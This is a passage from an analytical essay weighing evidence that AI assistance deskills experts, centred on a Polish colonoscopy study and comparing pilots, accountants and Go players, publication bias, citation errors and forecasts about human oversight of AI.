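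The same reasoning applies to radiographers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, participants gained 13.4 points when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would do more harm than good only if it were wrong more than about 74% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, the threshold is 58%.

An artificially high error rate therefore exaggerates the overall harm from the bias. It may also make the bias look weaker than it is in practice, since readers who notice frequent mistakes have a reason to be careful. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced readers who are used to good software might not notice if it gets worse. Real screening is also much more monotonous than the test, in which two-thirds of the cases had cancer. The effect in clinics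 could be well below 32 points or, for the rare cancer that good software misses, above it.

MASAI also doesn't guarantee that other software will help. American clinics widely adopted an older generation of detection software for mammograms, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit, as Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* The gains are less certain for open-ended diagnosis. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors might have scored higher if they had trusted the AI more.

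### How a study could link the two

To find out whether automation bias leads to deskilling, researchers would have to measure both in the same people, repeatedly.

Each doctor would take two tests at the start, one without AI and one with planted AI errors. After six months of ordinary work with AI, she would retake both on new cases of equal difficulty. A control group working without AI over the same six months would take both tests at the same times. Suppose a doctor initially finds 71% of cancers on her own and 39% of those the AI misses. If she later scores 71% and 25%, she has kept her skill but trusts the AI more. If she finds only 60% on her own while the control group still finds 71%, her unaided performance has fallen, though she might just be making less effort.

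The next step is to check whether the doctors with the most bias at the start later lose the most unaided performance. By the standard formula, detecting a correlation of 0.5 between initial bias and later loss would take about 29 doctors, and detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85. Each test would also have to include many cancers. With only 14, as in Nottingham, the standard error of one reader's score is about 12 percentage points, which could hide most real losses. Using 100 cancers would reduce it to about 4.5 points.

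Natural measures of bias and lost skill both start from a doctor's first unaided score. Bias is that score minus her score with a wrong AI, and lost skill is that score minus her later unaided score. A lucky first score raises both, so they would be correlated even if bias had no effect on skill. Researchers can avoid this by giving two separate unaided tests at the start and using one for each calculation.

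Even a genuine correlation could arise because less conscientious doctors both follow the AI and let their skills decline. A better test would randomly give some doctors a cue that reduces automation bias, such as the traffic light, for the whole six months. If they then did better than the other doctors when everyone worked without the AI or the cue, trusting the AI too much would be a likely cause of the lost skill.

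## What aviation and other fields show over longer periods

Airline pilots have worked with autopilots for decades, far longer than a six-month study of doctors would last. Some accountants and professional Go players have also spent years using machines that can do part of their job. Their experience makes it more believable that experts can lose skill to automation, but less believable that the Polish doctors lost much skill in three months, while they were still doing about half of their cases unaided.

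Most of this evidence is about earlier automation, not current AI systems. Most of the studies of pilots also compare groups at one point in time instead of following the same pilots for years.

### Airline pilots

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, 73% of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the plane's position and directs it along a planned route. They had flown the other 4,800 hours or so without the computer, so losing the ability to navigate without it would be deskilling.

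The pilots flew well by hand. In one test they followed a planned route without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. They missed 13 of 144 course, speed and altitude assignments during the arrival, compared with 5 of 144 when both systems were on. Casner and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of automation on this part of the flight. Yet only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both systems off.

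The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves, using radio beacons instead of the computer. Seven pilots misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot has to abandon the landing if the runway isn't in sight. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six didn't fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot finished without a significant error. All 16 had trained thoroughly with beacons, but none still practised with them.

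The pilots also had difficulty diagnosing failures. The researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, then made some instruments fail. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. The pilots disregarded correct guidance from the flight director, so this wasn't automation bias. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times.

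Casner and colleagues can't show that automation weakens pilots' thinking skills while leaving their hand-flying intact, because they had no earlier test of these pilots and no comparison group that had kept flying without automation. Most pilots might handle unreliable airspeed badly, whatever they usually fly. Navigation may also have been harder than hand-flying from the start, in which case the higher error rate doesn't show that pilots lost more of their navigation skill.

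Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study that does have a baseline. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them again after four months without flying. Their handling of the controls held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. This supports the contrast between the two kinds of skill, although these pilots had stopped flying altogether.

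About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked their pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with only 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow along mentally while the computer navigates. Inattentive pilots may also simply have made more mistakes that day. The same difficulty arises in telling lost skill from reduced effort in Poland.

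### Pilots with more and less recent practice

In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues cite an aviation study, Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), which compared 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) describes the task, a ten-minute simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, and the pilots had to stay as close as possible to the ideal path.

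Long-haul pilots strayed further from the flight path than short-haul pilots. Short-haul first officers had 3,438 flying hours on average and had made about 16 landings in the previous 30 days. Long-haul first officers had 7,204 hours on average but had made only two or three landings in that time. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or years since flight school.

Hand-flying could easily become less precise without becoming unsafe, so this result is compatible with the finding that hand-flying holds up well. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being more than 10 knots or 300 feet off target, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots strayed from the path, however slightly.

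*Flying the Needles* is weaker evidence that automation "erodes" flying skills than its subtitle suggests. Both the short-haul and long-haul pilots flew highly automated Airbus aircraft, so their practice differed mainly in how often they landed. Long-haul pilots might have become just as rusty in aircraft with little automation. The groups also flew different models, the A320 and the larger A340, and the long-haul pilots were six or seven years older than short-haul pilots of the same rank. Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft type could have affected the results, though Airbus designed the two to handle alike.

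Effort may also explain some of the difference. In the later analysis, 78% of short-haul pilots mainly kept correcting small vertical errors, compared with 57% of long-haul pilots. More of the long-haul pilots let small errors stand, which Haslbeck and colleagues describe as a passive, effort-saving way of flying. They assume that pilots do this with little conscious control, so it could be a habit that a reminder would change.

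Comparing the pilots with the Polish doctors doesn't lend much support to the claim that AI deskilled the doctors. By the earlier estimate, the doctors did about 840 unaided colonoscopies after AI arrived, or about 14 each per month, not counting screening patients. A colonoscopy and a landing aren't equivalent practice, but by monthly count the doctors resemble the short-haul pilots, who stayed precise, more than the long-haul pilots, who had two to four landings a month.

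Another study, described in Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, compared 30 airline pilots with a fixed standard. The pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. On all five, they performed below the level required for an American airline transport certificate, although they believed they had kept a high degree of skill. The standard is a rough substitute for a baseline, since pilots have to reach it to earn the certificate. But people usually prepare for a certification test, so the lower scores may partly reflect a lack of preparation.

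### How quickly skills fade without practice

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, provides the best estimate of how quickly people lose skills they don't use. It estimates that people without practice lose half of their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

The accuracy figure can be checked against Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the paper. Training raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average. The loss after t months without practice, also in standard deviations, was about

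0.25 + 0.08 × t

The loss reaches half of the gain, 0.745, after (0.745 − 0.25)/0.08, or about 6.2 months. This is close to the published figure, which comes from a slightly different set of results.

After three months, the formula gives a loss of 0.49, or about a third of the original gain. To produce the Polish result, the doctors would also have had to miss about a third of the adenomas they used to find, if they missed them at random. The similar fractions don't make the Polish result plausible, because the first is a share of what people gained from training and the second is a share of the growths that experts with decades of experience could find.

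The formula is also a poor guide to experts. It implies that people lose the whole benefit of training after about 15 months, which is implausible for a doctor with 27 years of experience. Most of the studies also had short gaps. The average gap for accuracy was only about a month and a half, so the estimate of 6.5 months depends heavily on assuming that the decline continues in a straight line.

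The six-point Polish fall is 1.2 standard deviations if doctors' true ADRs have a standard deviation of five percentage points, as estimated earlier. By the formula, a loss that large would take about 12 months without any practice. If the standard deviation is eight points, about the spread between the four Polish centres before AI, it would take about six months. Experts and newly trained people may vary by different amounts, so these figures could be well off. Still, a six-point loss looks very large for three months of partial AI use.

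The doctors also never stopped practising. In Tatel's data, even infrequent practice slowed the loss of accuracy by about 0.06 standard deviations a month, compared with an average loss of 0.08. If the doctors were still losing 0.02 or 0.03 a month, their ADR would have fallen by less than one point in three months. Tatel also notes that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it, so regular days without AI should have helped the doctors recover any skill they were losing.

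This argument is limited in two ways. The meta-analysis covers skills that involve movement, such as surgical procedures and sports, and leaves out tests of pure recognition. Spotting a polyp on a screen is partly recognition, which may fade at a different rate. The time scale also counts against a loss of skill but not against a drop in the doctor's effort, which could begin within days.

### An accounting team that lost its software

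The accountants mentioned at the start, from a case study by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, had much longer to forget their skills, because they had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), an earlier paper on the case, reports that they worked at an IT service firm. The software handled the accounting and reporting of fixed assets (long-lasting possessions such as equipment) until managers decided to stop using it.

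The accountants then struggled to do the work by hand, which caused significant disruption for clients, according to UQ SchoolsNet's *AI and skillsets* (2024). *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) attributes their difficulty to growing complacency among both the accountants and the organisation, with people paying less attention to what the software was doing, to keeping up their own competence and to checking the results. The paper adds that neither workers nor managers may notice such a loss of skill, which would make it hard to detect before the software is gone.

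This is a believable example of deskilling, because the accountants had gone so long without doing the work themselves. But the evidence comes from one firm, with no test of the accountants' skills before the software arrived and no similar firm for comparison. Part of the trouble may have come from staff who joined during those years and never learned the manual procedures, so had no such skill to lose. The team may also have struggled because it had to set up a new way of working at short notice.

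Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that even after this, the accounting manager thought the software was highly beneficial. That may be reasonable, since ten years of efficient work could outweigh a difficult period afterwards, especially if a firm can plan for the change. But a doctor or pilot who suddenly has to work unaided may have no time to relearn.

### Go players who improved

Professional players of the board game Go have improved since AI surpassed them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues used an AI program to judge 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They found that players' decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Players also tried more new moves, and the researchers' checks suggest that they were not merely memorising the programs' moves.

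These results measure unaided performance, because players may study with AI but can't use it during a match. They come from a before-and-after comparison, but decades of earlier games help show whether players were already improving.

An earlier study looked more closely at when the improvement began. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed about 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, they calculated

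gap = (chance of winning after the AI's preferred move) − (chance of winning after the player's move)

The AI estimates both chances. If its estimates are 55% and 52%, the player's move has lost her three percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 points.

The gap hardly changed after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. It narrowed markedly only after October 2017, when players gained access to programs they could run themselves. These programs showed how the AI rated each position and how it would answer different moves, whereas AlphaGo had shown only the moves it played.

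Shin, Kim and Kim also had a rough concurrent control. Players doing military service, who therefore couldn't learn from the programs, did not improve. They probably had less time for Go in general, so the comparison isn't clean, but it makes a general improvement unrelated to AI a less likely explanation.

An AI marked the moves, so players who copied its style would get better marks even if the style didn't help them win. But winners had smaller gaps than losers, so the measure does capture something about good play. It could also detect cheating. A 13-year-old professional who later confessed to using AI in an online match had an average gap of 1.0 points in that match and 2.4 in her others. Cheating is unlikely to explain the overall improvement, since the data end in March 2020 and the researchers say cheating is much harder in person.

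The improvement came in roughly the first 50 moves of a game. Players did not get clearly better or worse in the middle game, where positions are more complicated and less likely to repeat. So the Go evidence shows that experts can learn from AI without losing their other skills, but not that AI improves everything they do.

### Why the outcomes differ

The cases differ in how much people practised unaided, whether they found out about their mistakes and whether the tool could teach them anything.

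| Case | Unaided practice | Feedback on unaided work | Can the tool teach? | Unaided performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilots flying by hand | Some | Immediate, from the instruments | Little | No large loss evident, but less precise with few landings |
| Pilots navigating and diagnosing failures | Little or none | Often late | Only if they follow along | Frequent errors |
| Accountants | Apparently very little for years | Little, while the software did the work | Little | Serious difficulty |
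| Go players | Every match | Detailed analysis after each game | Yes | Better openings, little change later |
| Polish endoscopists | About half of the cases studied | Very little, since missed growths stay unseen | Possibly | ADR six points lower |

There are too few cases to tell which difference matters most. The evidence is strongest for practice, which is supported by both the meta-analysis and the comparison of short-haul and long-haul pilots. The endoscopists had plenty of practice but poor feedback, whereas a pilot can see on her instruments when she drifts off course.

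Detection software could provide some of that feedback when it is on, by marking a polyp that the doctor hadn't noticed. But the mark may appear before she has finished looking, in which case she can't tell whether she would have found the polyp alone. Go players, by contrast, make their own decision before consulting the AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls aviation the "best-established template" for deskilling, but also cites research on other technologies that suggests the opposite. Two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Another, covering more than 400,000 older adults, linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Neither result is strong evidence about expert deskilling, because the students were still learning and older people in good cognitive health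 may be more likely to use technology.

The review also describes a study that followed people for three years, in which habitual users of satellite navigation had a steeper decline in spatial memory. This is closer to a loss of existing skill, and these users may get very little practice at finding their own way. But people whose sense of direction was already getting worse may have relied more on satellite navigation.

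How much these findings apply to current AI depends on how people use it. Detection software resembles the cockpit warning system that Casner and colleagues disabled, because both monitor for problems while a person does the rest of the work. An AI system that writes a whole report or program is more like the accounting software, since its user may stop doing the task. But people can use such a system the way the Go players use theirs, by making their own attempt first and then asking what they missed.

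## How publication and citation shape the evidence

A six-point loss looks too large for three months of partial AI use, judging by how slowly people usually lose skills. Part of the explanation may be that researchers, journals and reporters all prefer to publicize striking findings, and a striking finding from a small study is usually an overestimate.

### Why a first significant result is often too large

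Suppose many groups of hospitals compare their doctors' unaided ADR before and after AI, each with about as many patients as the Polish centres had. Their results will vary by chance, even if the true change is the same everywhere. If readers hear only about the statistically significant falls, they hear about the groups whose results chance pushed down the furthest.

The Polish study's standard error is about 2.3 points, ignoring clustering, so a measured fall has to be larger than about 4.5 points (1.96 × 2.3) to be statistically significant. If the true fall was 2 points, a study of this size could reach significance only by overestimating it.

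The significance threshold would then lie (4.5 − 2)/2.3, or about 1.09, standard errors above the true fall. About 14% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so such a study would find a significant fall about one time in seven. The average size of those significant falls is

true fall + standard error × (height of the normal curve at 1.09) / (area beyond 1.09)

which is 2 + 2.29 × 0.221/0.139, or about 5.6 points. That is nearly three times the true fall and close to the 6.0 points in the Polish paper. The same calculation for other true falls gives these results:

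| True fall in ADR | Chance of finding a significant fall | Average size of the significant falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 40 | 5.4 points |
| 1 point | 1 in 16 | 5.5 points |
| 2 points | 1 in 7 | 5.6 points |
| 4 points | 4 in 10 | 6.1 points |
| 6 points | 3 in 4 | 7.0 points |

The last column hardly changes, so the size of a significant fall in a study this small is a poor guide to the size of the true fall. A significant fall is still some evidence of a real one, because it is 30 times as likely when the true fall is six points as when there is none. But a real fall in ADR could come from a change in the patients rather than from deskilling.

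This correction for exaggeration applies only if a less striking result would have gone unpublished or unnoticed. We don't know whether Budzyń and colleagues would have published a one-point fall, or whether reporters would have covered it. The Japanese and Norwegian studies, which found no clear loss, were both published, so selection may depend more on which studies people notice than on which get published.

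Exaggerated results also make later studies harder to interpret. If the true fall were two points, a second study of the same size would miss it about six times in seven, and many readers would probably conclude that the second study contradicted the first. By the standard formula, a study would need about 7,700 colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 26%, before allowing for clustering.

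### Incentives on every side

Being first helps a paper get published and read, and both the Polish and Japanese studies have been described as firsts. Budzyń and colleagues describe their Polish study as the first to suggest that exposure to AI might harm outcomes that matter to patients. A comment published alongside it in the journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the editorial on the Japanese study, credits that study with "the first robust evidence" that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. The accepted manuscript of the Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, went online on 19 July 2025, about three weeks before the Polish paper.

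The Polish researchers didn't register a plan for this analysis. They describe their exclusion criteria as prespecified, but there is no public record of when they chose the three-month periods or decided to drop the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre. Nothing suggests that they tried several analyses and kept the best one, and ADR is the obvious main outcome. But the p-value was 0.009 for ADR and 0.07 for adenomas per colonoscopy, so the main result would not have been significant if they had chosen the second measure as the main outcome.

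They also did not calculate the sample size they needed. A study this size has an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if it is at least about 6.4 points (2.8 standard errors).

Three of the Polish paper's 21 authors, Yuichi Mori, Michael Bretthauer and Mette Kalager, already had doubts about the benefits of AI in colonoscopy and had written a 2021 article called "Hopes and hypes for artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening". The paper uses its result to argue that randomised trials may exaggerate the software's effect. People who hold that view may find a fall in unaided detection easier to believe, and may look less hard for other explanations. But the same doubt applies to the researchers' own trial, ACCEPT.

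Four of the study's authors declared fees or equipment loans from Olympus, which made the software. These ties would, if anything, have discouraged a finding that reflects badly on that kind of product. The Japanese team included software developers, who had an interest in a reassuring result. Mori has links to all three colonoscopy studies. He co-wrote the Polish and Norwegian papers and holds a post at the hospital where the Japanese study took place. Because the three studies reached different results, the interests of one group of researchers can't easily explain them.

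Companies sometimes publish results that look bad for their products. Anthropic sells AI tools to programmers, yet it published its own trial in which engineers learned less when they had an AI assistant, and Scientific American's article on skill loss relies partly on that trial. A company can gain a reputation for honesty by publishing such a result, and this trial also suggested a better way to use the product. But nobody outside AI companies can tell how many similar trials those companies have left unpublished.

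Sánchez points out that researchers usually design trials to be large enough to detect a benefit from AI, but seldom large enough to detect harm. The evidence of harm then comes from small or weak studies, which are easy to dismiss even if the harm is real. A lack of strong evidence for deskilling is therefore only weak evidence that AI assistance is safe.

### How the result changed in retelling

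The Polish paper is inconsistent about how strong its result is. It concludes that AI exposure "might reduce" ADR, but its discussion begins by stating that exposure "reduced" it. The press release, as carried by the science news service Scimex, was fairly careful. It described AI as "linked to" a reduction in doctors' ability and mentioned the limits of an observational study. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* has similarly cautious text, although its full headline ends with "Study Shows".

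Later accounts of the Polish study were less accurate. In the abstract of their review, Heudel and colleagues call it a "multicenter randomized trial." Anyone who reads only the study's abstract could easily make this mistake, because it mentions random assignment, but the six-point fall didn't come from a randomized comparison. They also write that the adenoma detection rate "remained stable" with AI at 25.3%, though this was three points below the rate before AI.

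Their paper's title calls it a scoping review, which normally means a systematic search to map all the research on a question, but the abstract describes a narrative review, which allows more freedom in choosing what to include. This makes it harder to know how much weight to give their claim that the evidence is consistent across specialties.

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), which argues that AI safety research neglects deskilling, also mentions the random assignment without explaining its limits. The paper says that exposure to AI "substantially reduced their ability to perform their tasks", which is a much broader claim than a fall in one detection rate.

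The editorial on the Japanese study contains a different error, describing the Polish fall as occurring "especially among less experienced endoscopists". The Polish paper doesn't compare falls by experience, and even its least experienced doctor had eight years' experience. If anything, the larger falls at the centres with higher starting rates suggest that the better doctors lost more. The error could lead a reader to reconcile the two studies by concluding that AI harms beginners and helps experts, which neither study established.

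van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, calls the Polish paper a "landmark study" and gives three details that don't match it:

- The doctors had made "extensive use" of AI. The recorded average was only about 39 colonoscopies with AI per doctor, though the records aren't complete.
- Diagnostic accuracy declined by 6%. ADR isn't diagnostic accuracy, and it fell by six percentage points, not 6%.
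- AI may prevent the practice that experts need. The study didn't measure practice, which probably didn't decline much.

van Zyl does tell readers that the evidence comes from another specialty. Others give the finding in a single line with no qualification. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), a research agenda that encourages people to question AI models, has a reading list in which the Polish study "documented the loss of skills in endoscopists".

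The version that reached the most people may be a *Nature* news story of 18 June 2026, which Scientific American republished. Its headline is a question about whether AI is ruining our skills, followed by "Early results are in — and they're not good". According to the line below it, reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers". This is wrong about the engineers, whose trial was about learning something new, not losing a skill. It is also much more certain about the physicians than the Polish researchers were. The story quotes Mori calling for more studies to confirm the effect, but it doesn't mention the missing control group, the letters criticising the study or the Japanese result from the previous year. *Nature* issued a correction four days later, but only to fix a researcher's affiliation.

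Careful descriptions can be short. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* says in two sentences that the study was observational, that the reduction raises concerns about deskilling and that readers should interpret it cautiously. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* is also cautious, describing evidence that skill degradation "may indeed occur". *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* contrasts one observational study that suggests a decline with a prospective trial that found neither deskilling nor upskilling.

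*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) counts colonoscopy, alongside aviation, as one of two professions in which unaided performance has weakened under automation. It adds that none of the evidence shows whether a change in practice caused the weakening. This caveat is fair, but it addresses only the cause, and we first need to know whether the doctors' skill weakened at all.

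Sceptics can exaggerate too. Margondai and colleagues rightly call the field evidence "one contested observational study", but they also argue that the lack of a significant decline in adenomas per colonoscopy is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. However, adenomas per colonoscopy is largely a noisier measure of the same fall in detection.

Sánchez's review is the most systematic of the careful accounts. Sánchez labels each main claim as demonstrated, a signal, a hypothesis or a proposal, and classes the Polish result as a signal because it comes from a single study whose design is open to confounding. Before using a number from another review, Sánchez traced it to the original paper, a step that would have caught most of the errors described here. But the review reflects one person's selection of studies. It finds direct evidence in only one study and leaves out the Japanese and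 Norwegian ones, which makes that evidence look more one-sided than it is.

### Counting studies instead of citations

At least a dozen of these articles repeat the Polish result, but repeating it adds no evidence. To count the evidence, a reader can trace each claim to the people whose performance was measured and count each group once.

Some citation chains are short. The oncologist Rasha Aboelhassan, in *How Much Should We Depend on AI as an Oncologist?*, wrote that a review by Heudel and colleagues "shows" that repeated reliance on AI can erode doctors' judgment. The review's only measurement of doctors working alone after using AI comes from the Polish study. Those doctors were looking for growths, so the study didn't test clinical judgment in general. *Ontological deskilling* takes its account of how deskilling happens partly from the same review and the one by Natali and colleagues.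 The journal accepted Natali and colleagues' review eight days before the Polish paper appeared, so researchers had a theory of AI deskilling before they had a direct test of it in doctors.

Other chains make one result look like several. Human-AI Coevolution, an online list of research papers, includes both the Polish study and the review by Heudel and colleagues. The list describes the review as citing "concrete deskilling evidence", beginning with the Polish figures, so a reader who counts entries would count the same 19 doctors twice. News outlets also republish the same story. Kevin Crowston, a researcher quoted in the *Nature* story, noticed that the Economic Times had published that story "in the same words" under a headline about AI's biggest danger. Scientific American also ran a copy, so one piece of reporting appeared as three articles.

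Of the four references in the *Nature* story, only the Polish study measured experts' unaided performance after they had used AI. The others are a survey of opinions, the trial of engineers learning a new library, and the case study of accountants who used software without AI.

Among practising endoscopists, this leaves three primary studies:

| Study | Doctors | Unaided detection after using AI |
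| --- | --- | --- |
| Polish | 19 experienced | ADR fell by 6.0 points |
| Japanese | 53, excluding novices | No decline over three years |
| Norwegian | 6 experienced | Polyp detection fell by 1.1 points, not statistically significant |

They cover different doctors and patients, so it is fair to count them separately, although Mori's involvement means the research teams aren't fully independent.

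Averaging the results, with more weight on the more precise ones, is better than counting the studies two against one, because a study can be too small to detect a real loss. The Polish study's adjusted odds ratio is 0.69, and Pedersen and colleagues found 0.93 in Norway. Averaging the logarithms of these two ratios, each weighted by 1/(standard error)², gives a combined odds ratio of about 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.98. Applied to the Polish starting rate of 28.4%, that would be a fall of about 3.5 percentage points instead of six.

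Combining the two studies shows how much one more study can alter a conclusion that rested on a single result, but it doesn't give a good estimate of what AI does to doctors. The studies used different measures and share the weaknesses of before-and-after designs. If we allow the true change to differ between the two countries, the interval widens to 0.61–1.09, which includes no change. Adding the Japanese study would probably bring the estimate closer to no change, but would require that study's unaided detection rates from before and after the software arrived.

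### Looking for missing studies

Researchers often test for publication bias with a funnel plot, which sets each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely and evenly around the average of the large ones. If small studies with unremarkable results are missing, the plot looks lopsided. The test usually needs at least ten studies, and there are only three here.

No one seems to have directly tested for publication bias in the research on AI and deskilling. Sánchez did no meta-analysis, and counting citations can't reveal unpublished results. Other fields may add little. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched titles and abstracts from several leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found no papers on deskilling.

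The missing studies could easily exist, because any hospital that installs detection software can compare its records from before and after. Suppose 20 groups of hospitals did this, each with as many patients as the Polish study, and AI had no effect on any of them. The chance that at least one would find a statistically significant fall is

1 − 0.975²⁰

or about 40%. Clustering would make it higher. If only that group wrote a paper, its result would look just like a discovery. There is no evidence that this happened with the Polish study, whose researchers were already working together on a trial, but nobody has checked how many other hospitals have looked.

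National registries could avoid the problem. Norway's Gastronet, for example, already collects figures on polyp detection. If it also recorded when each clinic began using AI and which colonoscopies used it, researchers could register one analysis in advance and run it on every clinic, including those where detection did not change. Clinics that had not yet installed the software would serve as concurrent controls.

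## What the evidence supports in forecasts of human oversight

If using AI erodes experts' skills, the people responsible for AI systems may become worse at catching those systems' mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task with little human direction.

The argument that AI assistance will weaken human oversight is plausible, but the colonoscopy evidence supports it only weakly. Even if AI caused the whole fall in detection rates in Poland, a forecaster would need five more assumptions to predict a general decline in oversight.

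| Assumption | Evidence for it |
| --- | --- |
| Skill at judging an AI's reasoning or code fades the way skill at spotting growths does | Very weak |
| A loss that appears within three months lasts or grows for years | Weak, with some evidence against it |
| People who do a task worse also catch fewer of an AI's errors in it | Good for detection, weak for reasoning and code |
| People who train with AI will oversee it less well than today's experts | Moderate for learning over hours or weeks, unknown over a career |
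| Institutions won't make up for what individuals lose | Almost none |

If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true given the ones above it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A narrower forecast depends on fewer assumptions. For example, a prediction that endoscopists will overlook more of the growths that their software misses doesn't depend on how people check code.

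### From missed growths to missed errors

The colonoscopy data don't show whether reasoning is more or less fragile than perception, though pilots' navigation problems hint that it might be more fragile. An endoscopist may have only seconds to notice a small bump in a moving picture, while someone checking an AI's program or argument can usually stop, reread it, run a test or look up a fact. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, which is about diagnostic reasoning, leaves purely perceptual and hands-on skills out of its framework because they involve different mechanisms.

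The Polish study also can't show whether the doctors' detection rate kept falling, levelled off or recovered after the first three months. The longer Japanese and Norwegian studies found no clear loss, which is some evidence against a continuing fall. For AI systems that write and reason, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing studies don't establish a decline that persists after people stop using AI.

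Some kinds of oversight depend more than others on being able to do the task. A doctor overseeing detection software has to find the growths it missed, so if she has become worse at finding growths, she will probably be worse at oversight too. With code, a person might be able to test a program that she couldn't have written. She might also approve a faulty program because she didn't read it closely, even if she could have written it correctly herself. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's code was correct if it passed its tests. That assumption is risky, but it doesn't show that the developers had lost any skill.

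There is little direct evidence that using AI makes people worse at checking it. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that some of the company's employees worry about losing the deeper skills they need to write and critique code. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. On harder problems, people became less confident that they could prove an AI's answer correct but remained confident that it was correct. Each survey had only 21 to 36 respondents, the group changed somewhat between surveys, and there was no control group. The surveys also measured people's confidence in their checking rather than their ability to catch errors.

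Forecasts about the next generation of experts need separate evidence, because they concern people failing to acquire skill rather than losing it. In Anthropic's trial, engineers with an AI assistant were furthest behind those without one on debugging, which is close to what overseeing AI code requires. But that was after one short session, and some other ways of using AI improved learning. Nobody has followed people from training with AI to supervising it.

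Institutions can also protect oversight when individuals lose skill. A hospital can schedule practice, add a second reader or test its staff. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, note that the American aviation regulator already recommends more manual flying in quiet phases of flight. But if all the experienced staff lose the same skill at once, nobody is left to teach it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research for policymakers, says that weaker decision-making skills could impair oversight in critical sectors and that individual losses could add up to wider social effects, but it calls these possibilities "highly speculative".

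### Models built on the colonoscopy figure

Park and colleagues make a much bolder forecast. Their mathematical model predicts that once AI becomes capable enough, people will hand over so much work that they lose their skills almost irreversibly. The main equation is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and dH/dt is how fast it changes. D is the share of tasks people hand over to AI. The first part of the equation is learning, which depends on α and on the tasks people still do themselves. The second is forgetting, at the rate β. The small constant ε allows people who have lost all their skill to start learning again.

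To estimate β for colonoscopy, Park and colleagues used the relative fall of 21% in the adenoma detection rate over 12 weeks:

β = −ln(1 − 0.21)/12 ≈ 0.02 per week

Fitting the curve to a single time point only converts one number into another, so the curve has to pass through the Polish result. The researchers acknowledge that such an estimate has zero degrees of freedom, so no data are left to test the model.

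The estimate is also very uncertain. The published confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, which gives a β from about 0.005 to 0.04. If AI caused only one or two of the six points, β would be between 0.003 and 0.006. The formula matches the equation only if D is 1, meaning the doctors handed everything over to AI, but they did about half of the colonoscopies in the study without it. If D was 0.5 and the doctors learned nothing from their unaided work, β would have to be about 0.04 to produce the same fall.

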